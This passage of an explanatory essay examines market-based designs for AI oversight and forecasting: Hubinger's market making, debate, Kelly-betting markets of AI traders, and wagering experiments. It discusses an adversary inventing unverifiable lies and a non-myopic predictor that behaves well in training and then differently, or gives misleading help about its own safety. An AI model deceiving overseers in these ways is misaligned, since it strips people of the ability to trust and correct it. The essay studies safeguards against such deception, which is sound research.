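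In hindsight, this is what one should expect from arbitrage alone. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, even though its answers carry no information. A logical inductor can't do this, because its traders can also bet on single sentences and wait for the proofs, and it would lose money without limit if it kept pricing provable sentences at 50%. The consistency checks must leave out such bets because they are meant to grade forecasts before any answer arrives.

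## AI safety via market making: a price for what a judge will finally believe

Proofs settle the bets in logical induction, and official results settle them on Kalshi. Many questions people would like to ask an AI system have neither. For example, somebody has to judge whether a medical paper's conclusion follows from its data. The standard way to train a model on such questions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. But people can rate only what they understand at the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this trains a model on its supervisor's immediate, superficial wishes. Scalable oversight is the search for feedback that still works when the model knows more than the person giving it.

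In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed training one model, the predictor, to estimate what a judge will think of a question at the end of a discussion, when the judge is better informed. A second model, the adversary, writes the argument that will most change this estimate. The two take turns until the estimate stops changing, and then the judge reads the arguments and gives an opinion. After training, people discard the adversary and put their questions to the predictor.

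### The training procedure

Hubinger begins with yes-or-no questions. The predictor outputs the probability that the judge will answer yes, and a training run goes as follows.

1. The predictor reads the question and all the arguments so far, and gives a probability pₜ. In the first round, t is 0 and there are no arguments yet.
2. The adversary writes an argument xₜ, chosen to change the next prediction as much as possible. It can consult the predictor while it does so, including on other questions.
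3. The training program adds xₜ to the text that both models read.
4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat until the predictions settle or a set number of rounds is over.
5. The judge reads the question and every argument, and gives her own probability of yes, p*.

Training then adjusts each model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model has done badly. The predictor's loss for round t is

−p* log(pₜ) − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ).

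This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed and the judge's final probability in place of an event's outcome. It is lowest when pₜ equals p*. The same p* is used to score every prediction in the run, including the one the predictor made before reading any argument.

The adversary's loss is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

The reward for an argument depends only on the distance between the predictions before and after it. An argument that raises the prediction by 20 points gets the same reward as one that lowers it by 20, whether or not either argument is true. No prediction follows the last argument, so the trainers can use p* instead or run the predictor once more.

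### Three rounds on one painting

Suppose the question is whether a painting sold as a seventeenth-century Dutch work is genuine. Both models have the museum's file on the painting, which is hundreds of pages long, but the judge has time to read only the adversary's arguments. The predictor's loss uses natural logarithms. Early in training, a run might look like this.

| Round | Prediction before | Adversary's argument | Prediction after | Adversary's reward | Predictor's loss |
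|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | The white paint in one corner contains titanium, and painters could not buy titanium white before the twentieth century. | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.15 | A restorer repainted that corner in 1955. | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.70 | Tree rings date the wooden panel to the 1640s. | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The third argument hardly changes the prediction, because forgers can buy old panels too, and the run stops there. The judge reads all three arguments and puts the chance that the painting is genuine at 0.75, so the lowest loss possible in any round is 0.56. The predictor's loss was close to that in the first and third rounds, but it was 1.46 in the second, when the titanium argument had lowered its prediction to 0.15.

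The predictor could have avoided that mistake, since the repair was in the file all along. After many runs, it should learn to expect the reply about the restorer as soon as it reads the argument about the paint. Its prediction then stays near 0.75, and the adversary earns little from raising the subject. Eventually the predictor should answer 0.75 at the start, and no argument should change that answer. Hubinger is aiming for this equilibrium, where the predictor can give the answer the judge would have reached after the whole discussion, without needing the adversary or the judge.

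The adversary does not settle in this way, because any argument it learns stops working once the predictor learns to anticipate it. Hubinger therefore doubts that the adversary will be of much use by the end of training.

The rule for stopping a run affects what the predictor learns. If every run ends after three rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion after three arguments. If this run had ended after the first argument, the judge would have heard about the titanium but not the restorer. Waiting for the predictions to settle comes closer to what the design is meant to measure, but some questions may take far more rounds than is practical.

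### A trader who can change the event

The idea for the design came from thinking about a trader who can influence the event she is betting on. Suppose a Yes share costs p and a No share costs 1 − p. The trader has a budget B that is too small to move the price, but she can change the event's probability from p to q.

If q is higher than p, she buys B/p Yes shares before she acts. Each is worth q to her, so she expects to end up with Bq/p. If q is lower than p, she buys B/(1 − p) No shares and expects to end up with B(1 − q)/(1 − p). Her expected return is therefore

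B × max(q/p, (1 − q)/(1 − p)).

When q equals p, this equals B, and she gains nothing. On either side of p, her profit grows in proportion to the distance between p and q. Say she has $60 and the price is 60 cents. If she can raise the probability to 80%, she buys 100 Yes shares and expects a profit of $20. If she can lower it to 40%, she buys 150 No shares, which are cheaper, and expects a profit of $30. In the adversary's loss function, both moves count as 0.20.

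Suppose many such traders are watching the market and the price doesn't move. If any of them could still shift the probability far from the price, she would buy shares and do it. Hubinger concludes that a stable price approximates the probability after every possible manipulation, even if nobody has carried out the manipulations yet.

The market predicts whether the judge will finally answer yes. Arguments can change that probability, so influencing the outcome is part of the design, whereas in an election market it could be a crime. A stable price predicts what the judge will believe after hearing every argument that could change her mind. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, meaning a set of opinions that further argument would not change.

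### Who plays which part

The predictor is the market maker, and the adversary is the trader. The predictor learns its price through training, whereas Hanson's formula calculates the price from share counts. The judge's final opinion serves as the resolution, except that a share pays the judge's probability instead of $0 or $1. In the painting example, a Yes share would pay 75 cents.

The two designs differ most in how they reward the trader. Hanson's rule pays a trader only at resolution, while Hubinger's design rewards the adversary as soon as the prediction moves. If the adversary had traded with Hanson's market maker at b = 100, and the shares had settled at 75 cents, it would have lost about $85 on the titanium argument and made about $90 on the restorer. In Hubinger's design it earned 0.45 for the first and 0.55 for the second.

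The adversary also has nothing to lose, because its lowest possible reward is zero. It has no money at stake and isn't penalized for moving the price away from the final answer, so it lacks two of the properties that make real markets accurate. Accuracy has to come entirely from the predictor, which is penalized for every prediction that misses the judge's final opinion. The adversary's reward closely approximates the trader's profit only if the predictor's new price is a good estimate of the new probability, which it won't be early in training.

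Hubinger notes that the adversary resembles the liar in an older scheme by Katja Grace, in which a buyer pays a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Like Grace's scheme, Hubinger's works only with per-step myopia, meaning that each model cares only about the current step's reward.

### Answers in words

A machine that says only yes or no, without explanation, has limited uses, especially as it is bound to get some answers wrong. Hubinger therefore extends the design to open-ended questions. The predictor now gives a probability to every string of text that the judge might write as her final answer. Language models already work in this way, since they assign a probability to each possible next word. The judge writes an answer A at the end of the run, and the predictor's loss in each round is

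−log(probability that the predictor gave to A).

The adversary's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new prediction and the old one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, multiplied by the new probability and summed over all possible answers. It is zero if the prediction hasn't changed. Hubinger suggests reading it as a measure of how well the old prediction forecast the new one.

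Suppose the question is who painted the picture, and the predictor gives three candidates 50%, 30% and 20%. An argument about the signature changes these to 10%, 80% and 10%. The adversary earns

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.55.

This reward depends on how unlikely an answer seemed beforehand, as well as on how far its probability moves. With two possible answers, raising one from 0.1% to 50% earns 2.76, while raising it from 30% to 80% earns 0.53. Either change would earn about 0.50 under the yes-or-no version. An adversary trained on the new reward therefore has more reason to look for arguments for answers that the predictor had given almost no probability. That could help it find neglected truths, but the reward is just as large for a neglected falsehood that the judge will believe.

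Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend the idea beyond forecasting. They value information by what it adds to a decision, and design a reward for AI models that supply it. They present this reward as a generalisation of market making, but call the current version imperfect and want tighter guarantees on how far its equilibrium can fall short.

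### Questioning saved copies of the adversary

Nothing so far stops the adversary from making things up. If the museum's file contains no report of titanium, the adversary could invent one, and the judge has no time to check. Hubinger proposes attaching to each argument a saved copy of the adversary from when it wrote that argument. In the next round, the adversary can question this copy to look for contradictions, or examine its internal workings with whatever tools researchers have for reading a neural network.

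Suppose the invented report moves the prediction from 0.60 to 0.15. In the next round, the adversary gets the saved copy to contradict itself and shows the judge the contradiction. The prediction returns to about 0.60, and the exposure earns 0.45, the same as the lie did. Over many runs, the predictor learns that lies are always exposed and never affect the judge's final opinion. It stops reacting to them, so they no longer earn anything.

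The argument depends on lies being reliably exposed. If the copy gives consistent answers, or the judge can't follow the evidence against the lie, the lie stays in the record and the predictor is trained to predict that judges will believe such lies. Hubinger says only that he hopes the procedure will deter all lies that the next round would catch, and that these will include every lie.

### Using the predictor to check both models

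Cross-examination does nothing about the predictor, which matters more because people will go on using it after training. The worry is a predictor that plans ahead. Such a model might give good answers during training so that people put it to use, and then behave differently. Hubinger wants to prevent this by adding a term to the predictor's loss:

H("What is the probability that the predictor is non-myopic?" | M).

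Here H is the judge, M is the predictor, and the bar means the judge can consult the predictor before she answers. If she puts the probability at 30%, her answer adds 0.30 to the loss. A second term does the same for the adversary, again with the predictor's help.

The predictor thus helps the judge decide whether the predictor itself is safe. Its help should improve as it gets better at forecasting considered opinions, provided that training has included plenty of questions about oversight. But a predictor that had already begun to plan ahead could give misleading help, so the proposal relies on the judge noticing this change when it first appears and is still small.

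A model that makes predictions can still plan ahead, because a forecast that people read can help make itself true. If the judge sees that the predictor expects her to say yes, she may become more inclined to say it, which would lower the predictor's loss. In a footnote, Hubinger asks for a predictor that answers as though its answer would have no effect, and gives this as another reason to check for myopia.

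### How it compares with debate

Market making grew out of AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and the one that convinces the judge wins. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classifies market making as a variant of debate in which the debater is rewarded for changing the judge's belief.

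Debate and market making should produce similar results on a yes-or-no question, but Hubinger expects them to differ when many answers are possible. Two debaters can defend only two answers, so the judge hears the best case for the two most convincing ones. In market making, the next argument can support any answer, and a prediction is stable only if no such argument would change it. He therefore expects market making's equilibrium to be closer to what the judge would believe after full reflection. Both designs can still fail if the judge finds a false argument more convincing than any true one.

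Hubinger gives most weight to a difference in how far ahead the models have reason to plan. A debater has to think about the whole debate, because its early statements affect what it can say later. Anyone checking that it is safe must therefore work out whether its planning stops when the debate ends or continues into later debates and real use. In market making, neither model should plan beyond the present step, so the checker only has to find out whether either model plans at all. Hubinger expects this to be considerably easier, which seems plausible, but he offers no experiment. His argument also assumes that a model can write a very persuasive argument without the kind of planning the checker is looking for.

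Market making has an independent overseer, but one could be added to debate too. A drawback of market making is that two different models must be kept safe, while debate can use one model for both sides. Both approaches produce systems that answer questions and do not act. Hubinger thinks such systems would be enough if advanced AI is mostly useful for things like advising chief executives and researchers.

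Hubinger expected that developers could train both models by adjusting existing language models, but he could not say how well this would work and asked for experiments.

### What people have tried

Few experiments followed the original proposal. The AI Alignment Forum's page *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts, including the proposal itself.

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) is a notebook with a working toy version of the design, which won a prize as a project for a course on AI alignment. Its open-weight language models could play the roles the design requires. But Holmes had not yet implemented the training steps, so neither model learned from the exchanges, and he says the notebook falls short of evaluating the proposal.

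Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, also without training, in *From Competition to Coordination*. They prompted one model to play both parts. As market maker, it stated a claim, gave its reasons and put a probability on the answer. As trader, it then saw this judgement and wrote one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible in either direction. The market maker gave a new judgement based on all the trader's sentences so far, and the cycle repeated.

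The cycle stopped when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgements. This is a loose definition of equilibrium, because probabilities of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.60 would satisfy it even though the answer has just changed from no to yes.

The researchers used 16 models from three families and five sets of questions with known answers:

- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
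- Scruples has everyday dilemmas from online advice forums.
- CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and inference.
- Two parts of a collection called ETHICS cover basic moral intuitions (Commonsense) and fairness (Justice).

They compared the accuracy of each model's first and last judgements. The table gives the average change for each family, in percentage points.

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
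|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(For the GPT models on Justice, Gho and colleagues print −1.0. That is the average of four models, without GPT-4.1 nano, which gained 2.5 points.)

The results vary considerably around these averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models became less accurate in eight of their ten results, by up to 3.3 points. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes almost entirely from its largest model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three gained an average of one point. Only the Qwen models improved consistently, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 20 points on Justice. Gho and colleagues give no margins of error, and 18 of the 80 changes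 are smaller than one point, so many of the small changes may be due to chance.

They suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small models can't make use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve or are too sure of their first answer. The results only partly fit this explanation, since the largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, improved on all five sets, and its 13-point gain on Scruples was the biggest in the study.

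The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the trader and how much to extra thinking. The main comparison is with the model's own first answer, and by the end the model has considered the question at least three times. It might have done as well if the researchers had told it to think again, or had taken a majority vote over ten separate answers, but they tested neither.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but readers can't check this from the paper. The appendix includes the computing time, the prompts and graphs of improvement against model size, but no results for debate, and the main text doesn't explain how the debates worked. Gho and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, where they call market making equivalent or superior to debate and add that debate sometimes brought larger relative gains.

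Even taken at face value, the gains are not evidence for the central claim of Hubinger's design. That design uses arguments to train the predictor, and success would mean that its first answer improves until it no longer needs them. The gains reported here were measured against the first answer, and any improvement lasts only as long as the conversation. The market maker also gave its own opinion instead of forecasting someone else's, so the price was never settled against a judge's final belief.

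The trader was also told to argue "without making up information", and Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith and did not explore deceptive traders. They write that the framework allows for myopic agents, meaning agents that can't see earlier information. But a trader with no memory could still care about later rewards, which per-step myopia is supposed to rule out.

Using the same model in both roles may cause a separate problem, because a trader is unlikely to point out a mistake that it would make itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) raises a similar concern about debates in which the judge and the critic came from the same model family. The judge was supposed to check solutions for itself, but it probably did little more than approve the critic's verdict, and the two may often have been wrong in the same way.

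### A test that someone could run

A better experiment would measure whether the procedure rewards a model for telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a benchmark that measures this for oversight schemes in general. They list market making as one of these schemes, but so far they have tested only debate and some simpler ones.

They argue that the usual measure, the judge's accuracy, can be misleading. A judge who believed whatever the AI told her would have been right more than 90% of the time in their trials, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer that often. But she would have exercised no oversight, and she would still believe the model if it began to lie.

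Their alternative is the agent score difference. The researchers tell a model to argue for the true answer and record the probability the judge gives it. In a separate run, they tell the model to argue for the false answer and record the probability the judge gives that one. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from different conversations. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

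A small trial used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a version of the score based on the Brier rule, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and who spoke when. A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and one who heard a single argument for one side scored 1.23. When the judge could question a single adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, apparently because the conversation made it easier for the adviser to mislead the judge. Debate's lead over hearing no arguments is fairly small for a sample of this size, but the drop with a single adviser is large. The method also relies on current models being able to imitate a dishonest model when told to.

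To apply the test to market making, researchers could have the predictor give the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, and let the adversary attack the answer both times. The score would be the natural log of the judge's final probability for the answer the predictor gave. If the judge ended at 0.8 for true answers and 0.3 for false ones, the scores would differ by about 0.98, and the predictor would have a strong incentive to tell the truth. If the adversary could talk the judge out of true answers as easily as false ones, the difference would be close to zero.

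## Prediction markets with AI agents as traders

In the third family of designs, several AI systems with budgets trade with one another on a question, and people take the market price as the answer. This is closer to Kalshi than Hubinger's design, which has a single trader with nothing to lose. A system that has read the relevant medical trial can bet heavily on the trial's result, while one that is guessing should bet little or nothing. Systems that turn out to be right have more to bet next time. As on Kalshi, nobody has to follow the traders' reasoning, but enough of the questions must eventually have a known answer.

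If one company runs all the models, it may not need a market, since it can often put all their information into one prompt. Luo, Pennock and Wang consider the harder case in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), where the models have private data or tools and the operator can't look inside them. The operator could ask each model how confident it is and weight the answers by confidence, but a firm that wants more influence over the combined answer can tell its model to sound certain. If the model has to back its confidence with a stake, it can expect to lose by exaggerating.

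### How wealth becomes a weight

The role of wealth is easiest to see with traders who follow the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose a trader believes the probability of Yes is p, and the price of a Yes share is m. If p is above m, the trader spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on Yes shares. If p is below m, it spends a fraction (m − p)/m on No shares.

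Suppose models A and B have $50 each. A believes a claim is 80% likely to be true, and B believes it is 40% likely. At a price of 60 cents, A spends half its money, $25, on 41.67 Yes shares. B spends a third of its money, $16.67, on 41.67 No shares at 40 cents each. The two orders match, so the market settles at 60 cents, or 60%, halfway between the two beliefs. If the claim is true, A ends up with $66.67, two thirds of all the money. If it is false, A has $25 and B has $75.

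In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock derive the general rule. If wᵢ is trader i's share of the total wealth and pᵢ is its belief, the price is

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

the average belief weighted by wealth. When the answer is yes, each trader's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/m, and when it is no, by (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m). This is Bayes' rule, with a trader's share of the wealth in place of the probability that it is the one to believe. A and B each start with a probability of one half. A had thought a yes twice as likely as B had, so after a yes its probability rises to two thirds. If both models hold the same beliefs about the next question, the price will be about 0.67.

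A market's price can become more accurate even if no trader learns. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about how likely an event was, and the event repeated many times. The price closely followed the event's actual frequency only because money moved to the traders whose beliefs were nearest to it.

They also restate a guarantee from learning theory that, over any series of questions, the market's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any trader i by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6 points in all, which is negligible over 1,000 questions. The guarantee holds because a trader's share of the wealth grows by exactly the factor by which its forecasts have outscored the market's, and that share can't exceed 100%. This is true even if an adversary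 chooses the outcomes.

But the guarantee only compares the market with its best single trader. If every trader is bad, the price will be bad too. Wealth can also become concentrated quickly. If A and B keep their beliefs for 20 questions, and 16 of the answers are yes, A ends up with 99.9% of the money. The price is then almost exactly A's belief, even if an average of the two would be more accurate on later questions.

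Traders can slow this down by betting less. A trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets as if its belief were λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is its actual belief and m is the price. The price is then an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth times its λ. If B had staked only a quarter of its Kelly amount, the price would have been 0.72. In the simulations, wealth stayed more evenly spread among traders who bet less, but the price was more volatile.

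When all Kelly traders start with the same wealth, the first price is the unweighted average of their beliefs, a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates. The market can improve on that average only if money has moved to better forecasters, traders bet more on the questions they know most about, or traders learn from the price.

### Markets as learning algorithms

Computer scientists had studied the same updating rule under the name of online learning. A program combines forecasts from several experts using weights, and after each outcome it multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on how well that expert did. Nobody in this procedure owns anything, but Luo and colleagues prove that a simple betting scheme in which honest models reinvest their winnings can reproduce these multiplicative weight updates.

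Yiling Chen and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan found a different correspondence in 2010, for automated market makers such as Hanson's. In a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, expert i with total gains Gᵢ has the weight

exp(ηGᵢ)/Σ exp(ηGⱼ),

where η sets how fast the algorithm learns. With Gᵢ as the number of shares sold on outcome i and η = 1/b, this is Hanson's price formula. Here the possible outcomes play the part of the experts, and each purchase counts as evidence for an outcome. A large b, which makes the price hard to move, is the same as a low learning rate. The limit on the market maker's loss corresponds to the limit on the algorithm's regret, meaning how far it can fall behind the best expert.

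So an operator that can see every forecast and outcome could run the learning algorithm without the market. Trading becomes useful when the forecasters belong to different parties, who need a reason to report honestly or can best judge when their information justifies a large bet.

Markets of programs predate language models. In the 1990s, Eric Baum built an economy of simple programs that bid for the right to act on a puzzle. The winner paid the previous holder, made its moves, then collected either the next bid or the reward for solving the puzzle. Programs that overpaid went broke, much as in Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's auction, and the economy learned to solve block-stacking problems.

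Later researchers turned to classification, such as deciding whether an image shows a tumour. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) traces this work to Amos Storkey and colleagues, who used traders with a range of attitudes to risk, and to Barbu and Lay, whose traders each consisted of a budget and a simple betting function. The function determines how much of the budget the trader puts on each label, given the features of the case. Running the market over examples with known labels moves money to traders with more accurate functions, and the price of each label then serves as the classifier's probability for that label.

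### What a stake means to an AI

In a human market, money gives more influence to people who have been right and gives everyone a reason to be careful. Allocating influence this way only requires a record of each trader's gains and losses, as Barbu and Lay's market shows, because its traders were betting functions with no motives. Money encourages care only if losing makes some difference to the trader, and it is less obvious that it does for a model that has no use for wealth outside the task.

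**Play money** can work well for people. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites earlier findings that play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money ones, though real money improved accuracy on other events. People may bet play money carefully because they also care about their rank or reputation. For a language model, a play-money balance is a number in its prompt, and losing it does not alter the model. If the model bets carefully, it does so because its earlier training taught it to pursue whatever goal the prompt sets, or to write as a careful bettor would. The market can still use the balance to weight the model's bets, but the prospect of losing it is a weak deterrent to a model with some other goal.

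**Training reward** for profitable trades changes the model, making the behaviour behind those trades more likely, whether or not the model has any concept of money. But single outcomes are noisy. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but a forecast of zero would earn more whenever the die shows another number. Levy tested how much this matters using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, and treating each answer as a probability. One copy of a small model received a reward based on the correct number, and another received one based on a simulated yes or no drawn with that probability. In one run, the second copy did nearly as well as the first. In another, with different random draws, it ended up close to a copy that had learned only the answer format.

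This noise is why Levy used Polymarket prices as the training target for real events. A market with only AI traders couldn't use its own prices this way, because that would train the traders to agree with a price they set themselves.

**Real funds** put the owner's money at risk. The US trading platform Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). An owner whose agent loses money has good reason to replace it or cut its budget, so real funds select for profitable agents. But using dollars instead of tokens gives the model itself no extra incentive to be careful, unless its developers also train it on the results.

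### Does betting reveal what a model knows?

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested play money on its own. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted which answers would be right. In the control runs, the predictors only said yes or no. In the betting runs, they started with a million "LLMCoin" and bet 1 to 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, with instructions to finish with as many coins as possible. Each condition had nine runs of 600 predictions. After every 25 questions, the predictors learned which answers had been correct.

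The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). The betting runs rose from 75% at the start to 87% in the last quarter, while the control runs rose from 79% to 82%. This looks like faster learning, but the forecasters had a fairly simple pattern to learn. Two of the six models were much weaker than the rest, and a forecaster who always bet against those two and on the other four would have been right 86% of the time.

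The size of the stakes was more informative.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern may come from timing. The average balance grew from 1 million to 6.7 million coins, so the predictors could place larger bets in the later rounds, when they were also more accurate. But timing alone can't explain why only two of the 170 largest bets lost, because even in the last round only 87% of predictions were right.

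The experiment doesn't show that stakes are better than asking a model for a percentage, because Todasco didn't ask the control models for one. Even-odds bets also measure confidence only roughly. The expected profit on a bet is the stake multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the prediction is right, so a model that wants the highest expected balance should put as much as it can on its surest predictions. Its stakes then show which predictions it trusts most, but not the probability it gives each one. The predictors also bet against the operator at fixed odds, so there was no market price.

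Luo and colleagues designed a payment rule to make the stake more informative. Each model reports a forecast and a wager w, and after the outcome it receives

w × (its own score − a baseline score − c × w).

The baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers. With a proper score, honest forecasts are best whatever the others do. If a model's expected advantage over the baseline is A, its best wager is A/(2c), where c is a constant set by the operator, or zero if A is negative. With c = 1, a model should wager 0.10 if its expected advantage is 0.20, and 0.05 if it is 0.10. The operator then averages the forecasts, weighted by wager. Under the older rule that the researchers modified, a model's best wager was either nothing or the maximum allowed.

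The choice of baseline involves a trade-off. Suppose two models forecast 80% and 40% with equal wagers, and the baseline is the average of their scores. A third model that knows nothing about the question can report 60%. If the answer is yes, its squared error is 0.16, compared with an average of 0.20 for the other two. If the answer is no, its error is 0.36 and theirs average 0.40. Its error is 0.04 lower either way, so a small enough wager earns a sure profit. Using the score of the other models' average forecast as the baseline removes this arbitrage, but a model can then sometimes expect to earn more when a rival's forecast improves.

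The tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. A small added network learned from past payouts to set each model's wager based on the model's internal activity on the question, while the model stayed unchanged. In one test, 4, 8 or 12 copies of the same model answered a medical question, but only one, chosen at random, had the relevant abstract. Another used artificial forecasting questions where private information often makes the right forecast less certain, so the best-informed model can look the least confident. Across the tests, weighting by wager produced forecasts about as good as those of central methods that learn their weights from all the models' data. This is better evidence than Todasco's for using stakes as weights, though the models report only once and have no price to react to.

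### Reading other traders' information from the price

Galanis studied whether AI traders can react sensibly to a price. Three models, each starting with £1,000, took turns trading through a logarithmic market maker. They traded on whether a company would reach its profit target, which depended on whether sales in three countries were good. Each country had a 50% chance of good sales, and the traders knew the rule that linked sales to profit. Each trader had only part of the sales information, but together they had enough to work out the answer.

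In the version Galanis calls Hard, the company reaches its target only if sales are good in all three countries, and they are. Each trader knows about one country. The first sees good sales, but the other two countries must also do well, so it estimates a 25% chance that the company reaches its target. If the price starts at 50 cents, the first trader should sell until it falls to 25 cents. The second trader has to recognise this fall as good news, because bad sales in the first country would have sent the price to zero. Since sales in its own country are also good, the second trader should raise the price to 50 cents. The third trader can make the same inference and push the price to $1.

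The first set of 1,772 markets, run in January 2026, used eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares the median final price with the average belief that the three traders should hold before trading, given the design. Both are probabilities for the correct answer.

| Version | The company reaches its target if sales are good in | Countries with good sales | Average of private beliefs | Median market price |
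|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries | three | 0.75 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three | two | 0.83 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three | three | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very Hard | exactly two | three | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the Hard version, each trader's own evidence pointed to the wrong answer, so averaging their views could not produce the right one. The typical market still ended up favouring the right answer. Some markets failed badly, closing near certainty on the wrong answer, and these made the average error much larger than the median error. Teams of more capable models had fewer such failures.

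In the Very Hard version, each trader knows about two countries and sees good sales in both, so it puts the chance that exactly two countries have good sales at 50%. The first two traders should leave the price at 50 cents. The third has to reason that if sales in the country it doesn't know about had been bad, the second trader would have worked out the answer from the first one's trade and pushed the price to $1. That did not happen, so all three countries must have good sales, and the price should go to zero. The median market stayed at 50 cents. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better on the three easier versions but not on this one, where more of them stayed near 50 cents and fewer were confidently wrong. Stronger models are now available and may do better.

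Neither more rounds of trading nor permission to post public comments made a significant difference in the January markets. The traders would have immediately solved every version if they had truthfully shared what they knew, so the experiment is most relevant to models that can't share their information or have a reason not to.

Language models seem to do better at ordinary pricing. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), they traded an asset in a standard laboratory market and forecast its next price. GPT-4o's forecasts were off by 0.04 on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 0.09, compared with 1.54 for people in the same kind of market. Galanis, summarising this research, says the models kept the price near the asset's underlying value, whereas human traders regularly produce bubbles.

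### What a market would have to beat

Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI bots with ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals scored only 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

The bots gave their forecasts separately and nobody traded, so these were not market prices. For the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), Metaculus combined each team's forecasts using the median for yes-or-no questions, a rescaled median for multiple-choice questions, and an average for numerical ones. It picked the ten bots by their results on questions from the same tournament that the professionals had not answered.

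Selecting the bots greatly improved the team's score. In the summer tournament, the team of ten scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A market could in principle make this selection automatically, because weak bots would lose their money and their influence over the price. It would also adjust the weights gradually, whereas Metaculus gave ten bots equal weight and ignored the rest.

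The spring results suggest that a market could also give too much weight to the best bot. That bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference could be due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if the bots made partly different mistakes. A market of full Kelly traders with long track records might put nearly all its weight on one bot and lose the benefit of combining them. More cautious betting would preserve more of that benefit, though no weighting can remove an error that all the bots share. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) found an average correlation of 0.62 between the errors of different Claude and Qwen models on recent Polymarket questions.

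The useful comparison is therefore between a market price and the median forecast of a few well-chosen models with the same information. Metaculus's records would allow a first test without live trading. Researchers could give every bot the same starting budget, treat its past forecasts as Kelly bets, and check whether the resulting price is more accurate than the median forecast of the top ten bots. They would probably need questions from several tournaments. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 resolved Polymarket questions. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two.

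## Does it pay a trader to reveal everything at once?

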